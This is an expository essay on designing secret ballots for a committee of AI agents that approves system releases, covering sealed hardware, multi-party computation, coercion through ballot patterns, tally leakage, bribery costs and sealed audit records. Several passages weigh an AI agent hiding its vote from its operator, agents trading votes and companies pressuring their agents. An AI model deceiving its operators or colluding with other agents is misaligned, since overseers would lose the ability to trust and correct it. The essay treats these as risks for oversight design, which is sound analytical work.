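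The agent then reads the files, reasons about them and votes. Only its ballot leaves the environment, and the ballot must be yes, no or abstain. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a similar prototype that runs a language model inside secure hardware, so that several parties can ask questions about one another's private data. Duddu and He found that the hardware was not enough, because the model could repeat private data in its answers. They trained the model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites revealing answers. A committee ballot needs much less filtering, because a choice among three words can reveal little beyond the vote itself.

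The session could still reveal the vote indirectly. If an agent tends to reason longer before voting no, the time it takes is a clue. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, note that even a system that encrypts everything a model reads can leak how much text it handled. The host should therefore release all five ballots at a fixed time, even if the members finish early.

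The sealed environment encrypts each ballot for the key holders who will count the votes. It also chooses the random number for the encryption and never discloses it, so the company gets no receipt.

Finally, the environment encrypts the agent's reasoning and logs so that only the overseer can open them, and deletes the copy of the agent that voted. The copy that the company still runs on its own servers never took part in the session, so it has nothing to reveal. In this one respect, an AI agent is easier to protect than a human voter, who remembers the vote and whose landlord can demand to know it years later.

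### Secure hardware

On ordinary computers, the host could read everything in the session, so the companies would have to trust the host. Secure hardware, also known as a trusted execution environment, reduces the need for this trust. The processor encrypts the memory the agent uses with keys that the host's operating system never holds.

The overseer can check remotely that the right program is running. It sends the processor a fresh random number n, and the processor returns

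signature = Sign(Hash(program), n),

using a secret key protected by the hardware. A valid signature shows that genuine hardware has loaded the expected program, and the fresh number prevents the host from passing off an old signature as new. The overseer can compare the hash with the registered fingerprint if it covers the weights and prompt as well as the software. The encryption also stops the host from copying the weights, which companies might otherwise refuse to hand over.

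This protection slows a model only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chips. On ordinary server processors, the loss was under 10% and the added delay was under 20%. Slowdowns of this size would hardly matter to a committee that makes a few important decisions a year.

Security is the bigger worry, because researchers keep finding ways to break such hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one version of the technology, lists at least four attacks published from 2024 to 2026. Some involve attaching a device to the connection between the processor and its memory, so they are easiest for someone with physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. The processor derives the key that signs its reports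 from this secret, so anyone who steals it could make an unprotected machine look like a sealed one.

A deploying organization should therefore not run the secure hardware itself, even if the hardware passes every remote check. With a neutral host, an outsider has to break into the host's machine as well as defeat the hardware, though everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### Splitting the computation

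A committee that does not want to depend on one machine can use secure multi-party computation, which divides the computation among several parties so that none of them sees the case or the vote.

Suppose two servers have to add the secret numbers 12 and 30. The owner of the 12 splits it into 5 and 7, and the owner of the 30 splits it into 21 and 9. The first server receives 5 and 21 and adds them to get 26. The second receives 7 and 9 and gets 16. The two results add up to 42, but neither server has received the 12 or the 30. Real systems choose the pieces at random from a very large range, so one piece reveals nothing about the number.

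The servers can add secret numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two of them, and some other steps in a language model take several rounds of messages. The model repeats these steps for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion weights needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three and a half days.

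A release committee could perhaps wait that long, but it would have to rely on a small model. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for private computation with language models and found that none of the conventional ones had handled a model with more than 13 billion weights, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. They estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours per token. Faster methods that split or scramble the work without proper encryption have suffered severe attacks, some of which reconstructed the private input.

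Most of the 62 systems also assume that every party follows the procedure and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Those that split the work among three or more servers usually assume that the servers do not pool their information. For now, a committee that wants capable members has to run them on secure hardware with a neutral host. It could use split computation to count the votes, because counting requires much simpler arithmetic than running the members.

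Neither method stops replay, because both protect only the session. The company can still run copies of its agent on its own servers with whatever case material it has.

### Buterin's private voting agents

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed that members of online organizations use personal AI agents to handle routine votes and flag the important ones for their owners. According to MEXC, the agents would process private data inside secure hardware or by multi-party computation. Zero-knowledge proofs would let participants show they were entitled to vote without revealing their identities or votes. This would protect them from bribes and threats, and prevent small holders from copying the votes of large ones.

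These agents are delegates, so the proposal doesn't need to hide their votes from their owners. But in a March talk, *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) described an arrangement closer to a private session. A language model acting as a person's "shadow" goes into a box, reads secret information from other people and the organization, and outputs a single decision. Buterin wanted to let large groups decide questions that involve secrets, which they cannot do now because too many people would have to know the secrets.

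Such a box would also make replay harder, because the owner could run copies of the shadow but would not have the secrets it read. Buterin did not say whether the owner would see the shadow's decision. An owner who could see it could tell the shadow to vote yes only if a certain colleague earned more than a certain amount, and then learn from the vote whether the colleague did. A committee ballot that stays secret from the deploying organization prevents this, although a published total could still reveal something.

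The talk offers an idea rather than a design, and Buterin himself said only that "maybe with the right cryptography" it could work.

### What the company does before the session

A private session cannot undo the effects of earlier training, selection or instructions. If these have biased an agent, the host would still register it and protect its vote.

The simplest remedy is for the committee to write one prompt for all members. This removes the company's instructions, which matters because small changes in wording had large effects in Rehm's fishery game. But a company that has read the prompt can train its agent to vote yes in response.

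Neutral appointment deals with selection, as it may have done in ski jumping. If the overseer tests each company's nominees by running copies of them, replay becomes a tool for oversight. The overseer should seat the most accurate nominee rather than any that reaches a passing score, for a reason that an example from Kovařík and colleagues makes clear. Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan. If the robot cooperates, she gains 20, and if it cheats, she loses 100. She can run the robot beforehand to learn its odds, and it is worth trusting if it cooperates with probability q, where

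20q − 100(1 − q) ≥ 0, or q ≥ 0.83.

Bob therefore has no reason to build a robot that cooperates more than about 83% of the time. Similarly, a company that knew the passing score could make its agent just accurate enough to pass and use the allowed errors to introduce bias.

Or the host could choose the models itself, which would prevent the companies from training or selecting the members. It would have to avoid models from developers with a stake in the verdict, since some models slightly favor their makers. It would also need models that make different mistakes, and there may be fewer of these than there are products. Buterin describes the market as perhaps twenty models "that really are more like three of them".

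Letting the host choose the models does not prevent replay either. If the host picks models that anyone can rent and gives them a prompt that the companies have read, each company can replay all five members instead of just its own. It can do less with the results, because it can't retrain or replace the members. It could still campaign to have a strict model removed, or threaten to stop buying from that model's developer. The confidential case material would remain the main protection against replay.

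The companies might also reasonably ask what their seats are for if someone else chooses the models and writes the prompt. A seat on a committee of assessors lets a company contribute a judgment. A company that insists on supplying its own agent and instructions probably wants more than that.

### Should an agent keep secrets from its operator?

An organization has to answer for its agent's actions, so it has a strong claim to know about them. Developers also try to prevent their models from deceiving the people who run them. To use the fake credentials that protect human voters from coercion, an agent would have to deceive those people. A developer that trained a model to do this well could not be confident that it would lie only about votes.

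*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) describes a document that Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under this constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. An agent's own decision to hide its vote from its operator would be hard to reconcile with this priority.

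In a private session, the procedure keeps the vote secret, so secrecy does not depend on such an agent. The company accepts the rules in advance as a condition of having a seat, and the host enforces them. If the company later asks its own copy of the agent how the committee member voted, the agent can truthfully say that it doesn't know. The overseer holds the full record, so people can still examine what happened.

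This reply is persuasive about deception but less so about oversight. The overseer may find evidence of flawed values in an agent's reasoning, but only the company or the developer can retrain the agent, and they no longer see the record. The overseer also has to read the records carefully, which the International Skating Union apparently failed to do with its anonymous marks. A company that rents its model can consent only for itself, and the developer may have its own reasons to want to see how the model behaves.

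An agent's honesty can also expose its vote. A company can give its agent whatever part of the file it has and ask how it would vote. An honest agent will answer as well as it can, so the company can rerun the vote just by asking. Training the agent to refuse or mislead would bring back the behavior that the private session was meant to avoid.

The sealed environment limits what a faulty agent can do. The agent has no connection to the outside and can produce only one vote, so the worst it can do alone is vote wrongly. However, three faulty agents together can release an unsafe system.

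## What ballots and counts reveal in a small committee

A committee has to announce its verdict and may also want to publish the count or its members' scores. A company that cannot see into the sealed environment can still study whatever comes out of it.

### Ballots that identify the voter

Suppose the release committee asks each member to score the system from 1 to 5 on ten safety criteria, then publishes all five score sheets without names. A company can tell its agent to give top marks on the five most important criteria and to score the others 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2. There are 3,125 possible patterns for those last five scores, so another member is unlikely to produce the same one by accident. If the pattern is missing from the published sheets, the company knows that its agent disobeyed.

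Encrypting and shuffling the ballots doesn't prevent this, because the mark is part of the vote itself. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) calls the method the "Italian attack", after a practice once common in Sicily, in which coercers assigned each voter a pattern before the election. Australian voters rank many candidates, so a coercer has many patterns to choose from. According to *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018), the coercer can demand first place for a favored candidate, followed by an unusual ordering of candidates with little support.

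Written reasons reveal who cast a ballot more easily than scores do, because the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. A company can ask its agent to include a particular phrase that identifies its ballot. Even without such a phrase, the company may recognize its agent's ballot by comparing the published reasons with those that copies of the agent write about the same case.

The simplest remedy is a ballot with few options. A yes-or-no ballot allows only two patterns, and neither identifies a member. Even a third option can expose a member if it is rarely used. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) gives the example of a coercer who orders someone to vote for a candidate likely to get no other votes. If the candidate's total is zero, the voter disobeyed. A coercer could use "abstain" the same way on a committee.

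A committee that needs scores can publish the total for each criterion instead of the individual sheets. Nobody can then see the pattern of scores that any one member gave. Totals can still reveal extreme scores. A total of 25 means all five members gave a 5. If a company ordered its agent to give a 1, any total above 21 proves that the agent disobeyed. Publishing only whether the system passed each criterion would reveal less.

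Members' reasons should also stay separate from their votes. The overseer could keep the original reasons sealed and publish one joint explanation in its own words, without saying how many members gave each reason. A fixed list of reasons, as in Johnson's design, is safer than free text, but a member that may tick any combination of ten reasons can still choose among 1,024 combinations.

### Georgia's predictable shuffle

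In Georgia, people who vote in person feed a paper ballot into a scanner, which saves an electronic record of their choices. The public can request these records to check the results. The records carry no names, but each has an identification number, which should not reveal the order in which people voted.

*DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) showed that anyone could work out the order in which ballots were cast from the numbers the scanner gave them. One scanner model calculated each ballot's underlying number by adding 864,803 to the previous one and keeping the last six digits. Three ballots in a row might have the numbers 123870, 988673 and 853476. The scanner then replaced each digit with another and rearranged the digits, turning these numbers into 850934, 437941 and 614932. But every scanner of that model used the same rule for every ballot, and only the starting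 number varied. Crimmins and colleagues found that pen and paper were enough to undo the scrambling.

They disclosed the flaw in 2022, and the manufacturer released a software update, but Georgia did not install it. In 2026 Max Springer, a Princeton researcher with no background in security, gave the paper to an AI agent that cost him $20. Within a few hours, using only public records, he had recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia's May primary. Princeton CITP published his account.

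The order alone does not show who cast each ballot. With the list of early voters, Springer could identify only about 1% of early in-person voters for certain, such as the only Democrat to vote in a precinct on a given day. He then added scanner logs and check-in records for two places. In Heard County, the agent matched most of the 650 early voters to a specific ballot and the rest to within a single swap. It did about as well with 1,860 early voters at a busy voting center in Cherokee County.

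Groves (2026) reports in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* that state officials had mostly dismissed the flaw as too convoluted to exploit. One official said matching voters to ballots still involved a fair amount of guessing. There is no evidence that anyone has used the flaw maliciously.

Georgia responded by restricting some records and planning to scramble the order of others before releasing them. In *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026), Marilyn Marks, who runs an election transparency group, says the state should stop recording the identifying information instead of limiting who can see it. In November 2026 she and two other voters sued to stop a contractor that helps audit the results from receiving traceable records. The contractor says it removes an identifier from each record, but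 Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026) argues that this often leaves the ballots traceable. Crimmins and colleagues explain that this can happen because some files list ballots in the order of their numbers, so an attacker who knows the sequence of ballot types cast can try all one million starting points until one fits.

Brazilian voting machines once chose how to shuffle ballots from the second at which they started up, usually between 7 and 8 a.m., which left only 3,600 possibilities. They also printed the starting time on a public record. A committee's software could make the same mistake with five ballots. If it shuffles them, it needs a cryptographically secure source of random numbers, not a simple formula or the time of day.

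The company must also be unable to predict the random number used to encrypt each vote, because it could otherwise check the vote without asking the agent.

It is safer still not to store the order or exact time of the ballots. A later software update cannot protect records that are already public, and Springer's experiment suggests that an old flaw can become much easier to exploit.

### What the count gives away

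Even when ballots are perfectly hidden, the announced count reveals something about how each member voted, a problem called tally leakage. Suppose an outsider thinks that each of five members is equally likely to vote yes or no. If the committee announces that k members voted yes, the chance that any particular member did is k/5. A 5–0 result reveals every vote, while the chance is 0.8 after a 4–1 result and 0.6 after a 3–2 result.

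If the committee announces only that yes won, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.6875) / 0.5 ≈ 0.69,

where 0.6875 is the chance that the committee approves when this member votes yes. That is higher than the 0.6 after a 3–2 count, but announcing only the verdict never exposes a member completely.

Someone who knows how one member voted can learn more about the other votes from the count. If a motion passes 4–1, the member who voted no knows that everyone else voted yes. A company can infer the same if it has rerun its agent on the same inputs and is confident that the agent cast the only no vote.

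Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, give a formula for the expected number of voters whom a unanimous result exposes. For a yes-or-no vote it is

E = N × (wᴺ + (1 − w)ᴺ),

where N is the number of voters and w is the chance that each votes yes. With five members and w at 0.5, E is about 0.3. With w at 0.8, it rises to 1.6, because about a third of the verdicts are unanimous. A committee of fifteen with w at 0.8 would expose only about 0.5 members per vote, despite having three times as many to expose.

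Large elections reveal far less about how individuals voted. Kuriwaki and colleagues found that publishing the 2020 results by precinct in Maricopa County, Arizona, would reveal at least one choice of only 19 of the 2.1 million voters. Voters in smaller groups may still feel less protected. In *Your Vote is (no) Secret!*, Caselli and Falco found that incumbents in Italian municipal elections from 1989 to 2015 were more likely to be reelected where each polling area had fewer voters. They attribute this to weaker anonymity, although small communities might also favor incumbents for other reasons.

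### Rewards that depend on the count

A published count also makes votes cheaper to buy. When payment depended only on the verdict, a member accepted a reward R if pR > c. When payment can depend on the count, a replaces p, the chance of being pivotal:

a = P(paid if it votes yes) − P(paid if it votes no).

The member complies when aR > c, where c is still the largest reward it would refuse.

Suppose each of the other four members votes yes with probability 0.8. The fifth member's vote then decides the verdict with probability 0.15, so a company that sees only the verdict has to offer that member about 6.5c. If the company can also see the count, it can promise to pay only for a unanimous yes. The member's vote then decides the payment whenever the other four all vote yes, which happens with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so the required offer falls to about 2.4c.

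A reward for unanimity never goes to a member that voted no, so the company's average payment falls even further, from about 6.3c to c, the same as if it could see the vote.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025) prove in *B-Privacy* that a briber does best by paying a member whenever the published result is more likely if that member voted yes than if they voted no. In this example, no rule that uses the count can raise *a* above 0.41. When the other members are evenly divided, seeing the count does not lower the price, because *a* is 0.375 with or without it. The count therefore helps a briber most when the committee leans toward yes, which is where secrecy had seemed to offer the most protection.

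A company can also offer the unanimity reward to all five members. A member that expects the other four to accept then knows that voting no would forfeit the reward, so an offer just above c is enough. If payment depended only on the verdict, the same member would expect to be paid even if it voted no. If one member always voted no, nobody could earn the unanimity reward, but the company could reward a 4–1 result instead.

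### Learning from many counts

A company that wants to select a compliant agent can watch results over many cases. Suppose one version of its agent votes yes 90% of the time on borderline cases and another does so 50% of the time. A rough way to estimate how many results the company needs is to require the gap between the two versions to be at least two standard errors. A standard error measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance. This gives

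n = 4σ² / g²,

where n is the number of results, σ² is the variance of each result and g is the gap between the two versions' averages.

A single visible vote from the evenly divided version has a variance of 0.25, and the gap is 0.4, so the company needs about 6 votes. If it sees only the count, the other four members' votes add variance. When each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the total variance is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the company needs about 31 counts. If it sees only verdicts, the gap shrinks to 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15, and it needs about 44 verdicts.

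Hiding the count therefore slows this kind of selection only modestly. The main protection comes from the company not knowing how the others voted. If it could predict their votes perfectly, it could subtract them from each count and would again need only about 6 results.

### Publishing less

The table compares the effects of hiding the count and enlarging the committee. Each other member votes yes with probability 0.8 in the price calculations and 0.5 in the last column.

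| Members | Published result | Reward needed | Results needed to tell the two versions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | count | 2.4c | 31 |
| 5 | verdict only | 6.5c | 44 |
| 15 | count | 4.0c | 94 |
| 15 | verdict only | 109c | 142 |

Buying a single vote costs much more in a larger committee only if the count stays hidden. These figures again depend on the assumption that members vote independently.

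If only the verdict is announced, the public cannot tell whether a system passed unanimously or by one vote, and a narrow approval might be a good reason to release it more cautiously. The result is also harder to check, because the key holders can no longer decrypt and publish the total. *Coercion resistance in electronic voting* (Yang, 2023) describes protocols that solve this with "tally hiding", in which the key holders compute the winner from the encrypted votes and prove that they did so correctly, without revealing the count. Yang found flaws in several earlier protocols, including some that handled ties badly or leaked information when voters ranked candidates equally. Five yes-or-no votes with no ties should be an easier case.

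One compromise is to combine small groups. *Cast vote records* merged some precincts to avoid revealing how individual Americans voted. Similarly, a release committee could announce each verdict immediately but publish only one combined count for the whole year. The public would learn how often members disagreed, and a company could not tie a reward to the count in a single case. But the yearly total would still help the company judge its agent's general tendency, because the average of 31 counts is the same whether the committee publishes them separately or together.

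In *Risk-Limiting Tallies*, officials leave a random selection of votes uncounted, so a coerced voter can claim that theirs was among them. A committee could collect five votes and count three at random. If all three were no, a member ordered to vote yes could say that the draw had left their vote out, which happens 40% of the time. However, the draw would reverse a 3–2 verdict 30% of the time. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* acknowledges the objection that leaving votes uncounted is undemocratic. Breckenridge and colleagues consider such methods unacceptable in many settings because small electorates and close votes make errors more likely. Figure skating had a similar problem when its random choice of judges affected who won medals.

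Breckenridge and colleagues instead add random noise to the published count and announce the true winner alongside it. Unlike flipping votes before the count, this never changes the verdict. They mainly test noise that stays within 10% of the total vote 95% of the time. With five equal votes, 10% is half a vote, so anyone could round the published figure to the nearest whole vote and recover the true count 95% of the time. Noise large enough to hide one vote in five would make the count nearly useless. It also could not protect members better than announcing the verdict alone, since the committee would publish the verdict anyway.

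### When some votes count for more

Noise is more useful when votes have different weights, because an exact total can reveal how each member voted even if the result is not unanimous. Suppose three members have weights of 3.5, 2 and 1, and yes wins 4.5 to 2. Only 3.5 and 1 add up to 4.5, so the total reveals every vote. Johnson's design creates this risk by giving agents with better reputations more weight.

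Breckenridge and colleagues tested whether vote totals reveal individual choices, using 3,844 votes at 31 online organizations that weight members' votes by how many digital tokens they hold. Each member's choice was public, so the researchers could try to reconstruct the choices from the totals alone and then check the results. They identified at least one voter's choice in 81% of the votes and every voter's choice in 29%. When 45 or fewer people had voted, they recovered every choice 90% of the time.

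They then simulated how much a briber would have to spend for a 90% chance of reversing the result. Compared with publishing every vote, adding noise multiplied the cost by 1.5 on average, and announcing only the winner multiplied it by 2.9. In the 649 cases where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, the multipliers were 4.1 and 14.2. These estimates depend on assumptions about what voters wanted, which the records do not show.

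The gains were small elsewhere mainly because a few large holders dominated the voting. If one member has more than half the weight, the verdict alone reveals how that member voted, so neither noise nor a hidden count can conceal that vote. A five-member committee can avoid this by giving every member an equal vote.

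## What overseers can check without exposing votes

A secret ballot protects an agent from its company, but it also makes a miscount, a faulty member or a secret deal harder to notice. Reading every vote would help the overseer notice these problems, but an archive of votes might leak, and the overseer might make poor use of it, as the International Skating Union did with its sole access to judges' names. Overseers can do most checks with much less than the full set of votes.

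| What the overseer needs to establish | Least disclosure that would do it | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Only members voted, once each | The member list and the signatures on the encrypted ballots | Anyone |
| The verdict follows from the ballots | Proofs that the ballots are valid and the count is correct | Anyone |
| Each member is competent | Verdicts of copies of the agents on cases with known answers | The overseer |
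| No member is biased | Total yes votes over many panels, with and without that member | The overseer |
| No members are trading votes | How often each pair agrees on each other's cases and on other cases | The overseer |
| No company coerced its agent | Instructions, replacements and missing ballots | The overseer |
| What went wrong after a bad decision | The reasoning, and if necessary the votes, in that one case | Several overseers acting together |

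The first two checks use the signatures and zero-knowledge proofs of an encrypted vote, so nobody has to decrypt individual ballots. The overseer can check competence as when choosing members, by testing copies of each agent on cases with known answers. This partly answers the companies' complaint that they could not tell if a member started voting at random. If copies of an agent keep changing their verdict on a clear-cut case, the agent is probably faulty.

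### Why no voting system can offer everything

Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues (2010) proved in *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes* that universal verifiability conflicts with both receipt-freeness and unconditional privacy. Unconditional privacy means that nobody, even with unlimited computing power, can ever learn more about the votes than the result reveals.

A universally verifiable system cannot have unconditional privacy unless every registered voter votes. Suppose an attacker copies the board from the earlier example, where the five encrypted ballots contain three yes votes, and deletes member 1's ballot from the copy. The other four ballots could have come from a vote in which member 1 did not vote, so they also have exactly one correct result. They multiply to (6, 1), an encryption of 2. With enough computing power, the attacker can find this total, subtract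 it from 3 and conclude that member 1 voted yes.

In this example the attacker could have decrypted member 1's ballot directly. The subtraction matters because it works against any system of this kind, however it hides the votes.

The argument fails if a valid count requires every registered voter's ballot, because the four remaining ballots then have no result to subtract. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues leave open whether such a system exists, and consider the requirement unrealistic because a few absent voters could block an election. A committee of five could require all five ballots, but any company could then block the decision by switching off its agent, unless a substitute voted.

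Universal verifiability also rules out receipt-freeness if voters have no private channel to the voting authorities. Anyone can check the count only if each ballot corresponds to exactly one vote. If a voter computes its ballot from its name, its vote, a private random number and public information, the random number proves how it voted. A company that learned the random number 3 could confirm its agent's yes this way.

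Both results apply to systems that count the votes for each option and can list who voted. They also assume that every message between voters and authorities is public, and that there are no voting booths or tamper-resistant devices. Practical systems relax one of these conditions or accept weaker secrecy. In most encrypted systems, votes stay private only until somebody breaks the encryption. These systems can avoid receipts by using a private channel or a device that never reveals its random number, such as the sealed environment. One system that Chevallier-Mames and colleagues discuss hides votes unconditionally from other voters, but the authorities can open every ballot if they all conspire.

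They suggest that the right compromise depends on the election. In a national election, unconditional privacy is important, and large-scale vote buying is hard to conceal. On a company board, outsiders can often infer the largest shareholders' votes from the result anyway, but a shareholder with 40% of the votes may be tempted to buy another 10%, so receipt-freeness is more important for a board. The release committee is closer to a company board than to a national election.

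Restricting access to the board leaves the companies with no ballots to decrypt twenty years later, but they can no longer check the count themselves.

### Britain's numbered ballots

A court can use the number on a British ballot to find out who cast it. When a voter receives a ballot paper, an official writes the voter's number from the electoral register beside the ballot's number on a separate list. Wychavon District Council explains that officials seal the ballots and the list after the vote. Only an election court investigating alleged fraud can allow anyone to open them, and only if the hearing requires it.

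The Home Secretary said in a written answer in Hansard (1951) that the numbers were there to let a court trace invalid or fraudulent votes, and that the procedure had not changed since the Ballot Act of 1872. Without the numbers, a court that found an impersonator had voted could not tell which ballot to remove from the count.

Neither record alone shows how someone voted, because the ballots show only votes and ballot numbers, and the list connects those numbers to people. The law also protects the number while officials handle the ballots. Richmond Council's *Notification of secrecy requirements* warns people at a count that they can be fined or imprisoned for trying to read the number on the back of a ballot.

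*Part I Parliamentary and Local Government Franchise and its Exercise*, a section of British election law, allows someone who votes as another person's proxy to tell that person, but nobody else, how they voted.

The Scottish Law Commission uses the term "qualified secrecy" in its work on reforming these rules. Voters have to trust officials to keep the packets closed, just as members of an AI committee would have to trust the overseer not to share their votes with the companies.

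### A sealed record for five members

The release committee could copy the British separation of votes from names. After each vote, the sealed environment would produce two encrypted files. One would list each agent's vote, reasoning, and logs under a random number, and the other would show which number belonged to which member. Each file would have its own key, so overseers could study the reasoning behind a bad decision without learning whose it was. If all five agents had misread the same test result, overseers would not need to open the list of names.

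Five overseers would each hold one share of each key, and any three together could open a file. The overseers might be a regulator, a court, a university, a standards body and an audit firm that does no other work for the deploying organizations. No deploying organization would hold a share.

The institutions that count the votes could bypass these safeguards by decrypting the signed ballots on the board. The committee should therefore create new counting keys for each vote, and the keyholders should delete them after the deadline for challenging the result.

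The committee's rules should state in advance when overseers may open a file. Reasonable grounds would include serious harm caused by a released system, a dispute over the count, statistical signs of bias, and evidence that a company had pressured its agent. A company's wish to know how its agent performed would not be enough. Each order should cover one case, and revealing the names should require a separate order.

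The time limit is a compromise. A flaw in a released system might take two years to cause harm, but as long as the record exists, a company that obtains it can use it to retrain its next agent. Three years might be reasonable for a committee that decides on software releases. Each year's files would use new keys, and the overseers would delete their shares when the limit expired. Once three of the five had done so, the other two could not open the files, even if they had secretly kept their shares.

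A public log would record the date of every opening, the grounds, the case and the overseers who took part. The overseers could keep their shares in secure hardware that adds an entry to the log before it uses a share. This would prevent casual browsing, but three overseers could still conspire if they could also defeat the hardware.

The overseers also have to avoid revealing votes through what they do after opening a file. If they removed one agent the following week, its company could guess how it had voted. They could instead explain the committee's mistake without identifying anyone and replace members only on fixed dates, when other members were also rotating off.

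### The cost of requiring every key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not recover the result of its 2025 election because one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part of the decryption key (Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Three trustees each held part of the key for Helios, the association's online voting system, and Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result. The association chose this rule so that no two trustees could learn individual votes or rig the outcome on their own.

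The members had spent a month voting to fill seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. The association decided to rerun the election and require only two of the three keys. One reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Another suggested requiring three of five keys.

The table compares these rules, assuming each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of being willing to conspire.

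| Keys needed | Chance that nobody can open the record | Chance that enough holders would conspire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Requiring three of five keys is much safer than requiring two of three, against both conspiracy and lost keys, though it means finding two more trustworthy institutions. Requiring all three keys in a three-key system gives the best protection against conspiracy, but one careless holder can destroy the record by losing a key.

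If a committee loses the key after a system has caused harm, it loses access to the agent's original reasoning. It could run the agent again, as an association can repeat an election, but the agent might reason differently the second time. The overseers should therefore test their shares of the key regularly on a dummy file.

### Hiding votes for a while or for good

Several proposals from 2026 avoid the need for sealed records by hiding votes only until voting closes. On Cardano, representatives' votes are currently visible as they cast them, and representatives can change their votes until the decision is final. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* suggests two ways to hide the votes. Representatives could publish a fingerprint of their vote and reveal the vote itself later, but anyone who disliked the emerging result could refuse to reveal theirs. Or they could encrypt their votes,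 and a group of trustees could decrypt them all after the deadline. Both methods still let everyone see who has taken part.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) proposes temporary secrecy for a system in which people can vote directly or pass their vote to a delegate. When everyone can see these choices, delegates who are already popular attract even more votes, and if one of them fails to vote, many votes are lost at once. Under the proposal, voters encrypt a ranked list of delegates and a fallback vote of their own. In simulations based on real voting data, this reduced the share of votes lost to such failures from 26% to 3%. The improvement comes from the backup choices as well as the secrecy.

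While voting is open, a coerced voter can vote again, as in Estonia's elections, and the coercer cannot tell whether the new ballot repeats the first choice or changes it. But the coercer can see how many ballots the voter has submitted, so an order to submit exactly one defeats this defense. After the deadline, the system publishes every final choice, so a coercer can also wait and check the voter's choice then. Li and Pournaras accept this loss of secrecy so that anyone can recompute the result.

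Johnson lets whoever sets up the knowledge base choose between publishing the votes after voting closes and using a system in which each agent can confirm that its vote counted without anyone linking votes to agents. The reasons that agents attach to their votes also help with audits. If many entries that agents marked "well-sourced" later prove wrong, the agents are probably judging sources badly, and an overseer could discover this without knowing which agent chose which reason.

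Temporary secrecy, like a commit-reveal scheme, prevents copying but not later punishment. A company that knows it will see its agent's vote next week can promise a reward or threaten retraining as effectively as if it were watching now. To buy the vote, it again needs to offer only slightly more than c, instead of c/p.

Publishing votes still suits delegates such as Cardano's representatives. But an assessor's vote should stay hidden from its company permanently, even after the assessor retires, because the vote could help the company train a successor.

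### Publishing conflicts without names

A committee can also publish information about its members' interests instead of their votes. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) studies a panel of experts who submit sealed reports under their own names. Each expert has a conflict of interest that favors one answer, and an auditor knows which. Once all the reports are in, the auditor can disclose each expert's conflict, reveal nothing, or publish only how many experts have a conflict in each direction.

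The count of experts with an interest in each answer helps readers interpret the reports. Suppose three of five experts have a reason to say yes and two have a reason to say no. If four say yes, at least one of them went against its own interest, which makes the result more convincing. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for experts who behave in a given way, the reports and the count reveal as much about the right answer as the reports and a full list of conflicts.

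However, the three policies create different incentives. In the model, people eventually learn the right answer and judge how able each expert is. If everyone knows that an expert had a conflict of interest that favored yes, a mistaken yes does little harm to the expert's reputation, because any expert in that position might have said the same. If the conflict stays hidden, the expert has no such excuse, and a mistaken yes hurts their reputation more.

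When only the count is published and one expert reports against its conflict of interest, the number of yes reports no longer matches the number of experts who had an interest in saying yes. Observers know that somebody followed the evidence, but not who, so they have to reconsider every report on the panel.

Lukyanov and Salakhov start from a panel on which everybody follows their conflicts. They measure how quickly the reputational reward for following the evidence grows as experts begin to do so. In a very large panel, the rates are in the ratio 1:4:5 for naming conflicts, hiding them and publishing the count. Their formula gives a different ranking for small panels:

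g = 5/4 − 5/(2N) + (N + 5)/(N × 2ᴺ⁺¹),

where N is the number of experts and g is the incentive from publishing the count, divided by the incentive from hiding conflicts.

| Experts | Conflicts named | Conflicts hidden | Only the count published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 1 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Very many | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Publishing the count works better than hiding the conflicts only when there are at least ten experts. But if nobody ever learns the right answer, publishing the count is the only one of the three policies that produces any incentive at this starting point. This could matter to a release committee, because if it rejects a system, nobody may ever learn whether that system was safe.

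These exact ratios depend on several assumptions. There are two possible answers, equally likely to be right, and conflicts in either direction are equally common and independent of one another. Experts do not know their own ability and cannot see the count before they report. Outsiders cannot work out who has which conflict. This last assumption fails in the release example, because everyone knows which two companies have built products on the system.

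The results apply only partly to a secret ballot. The information result still helps, because the number of yes votes and the count of conflicts are enough to interpret the committee's decision without names. But this requires showing the public the number of yes votes, which causes tally leakage. The incentive result depends on observers judging each expert's report, which they cannot do if the votes are secret.

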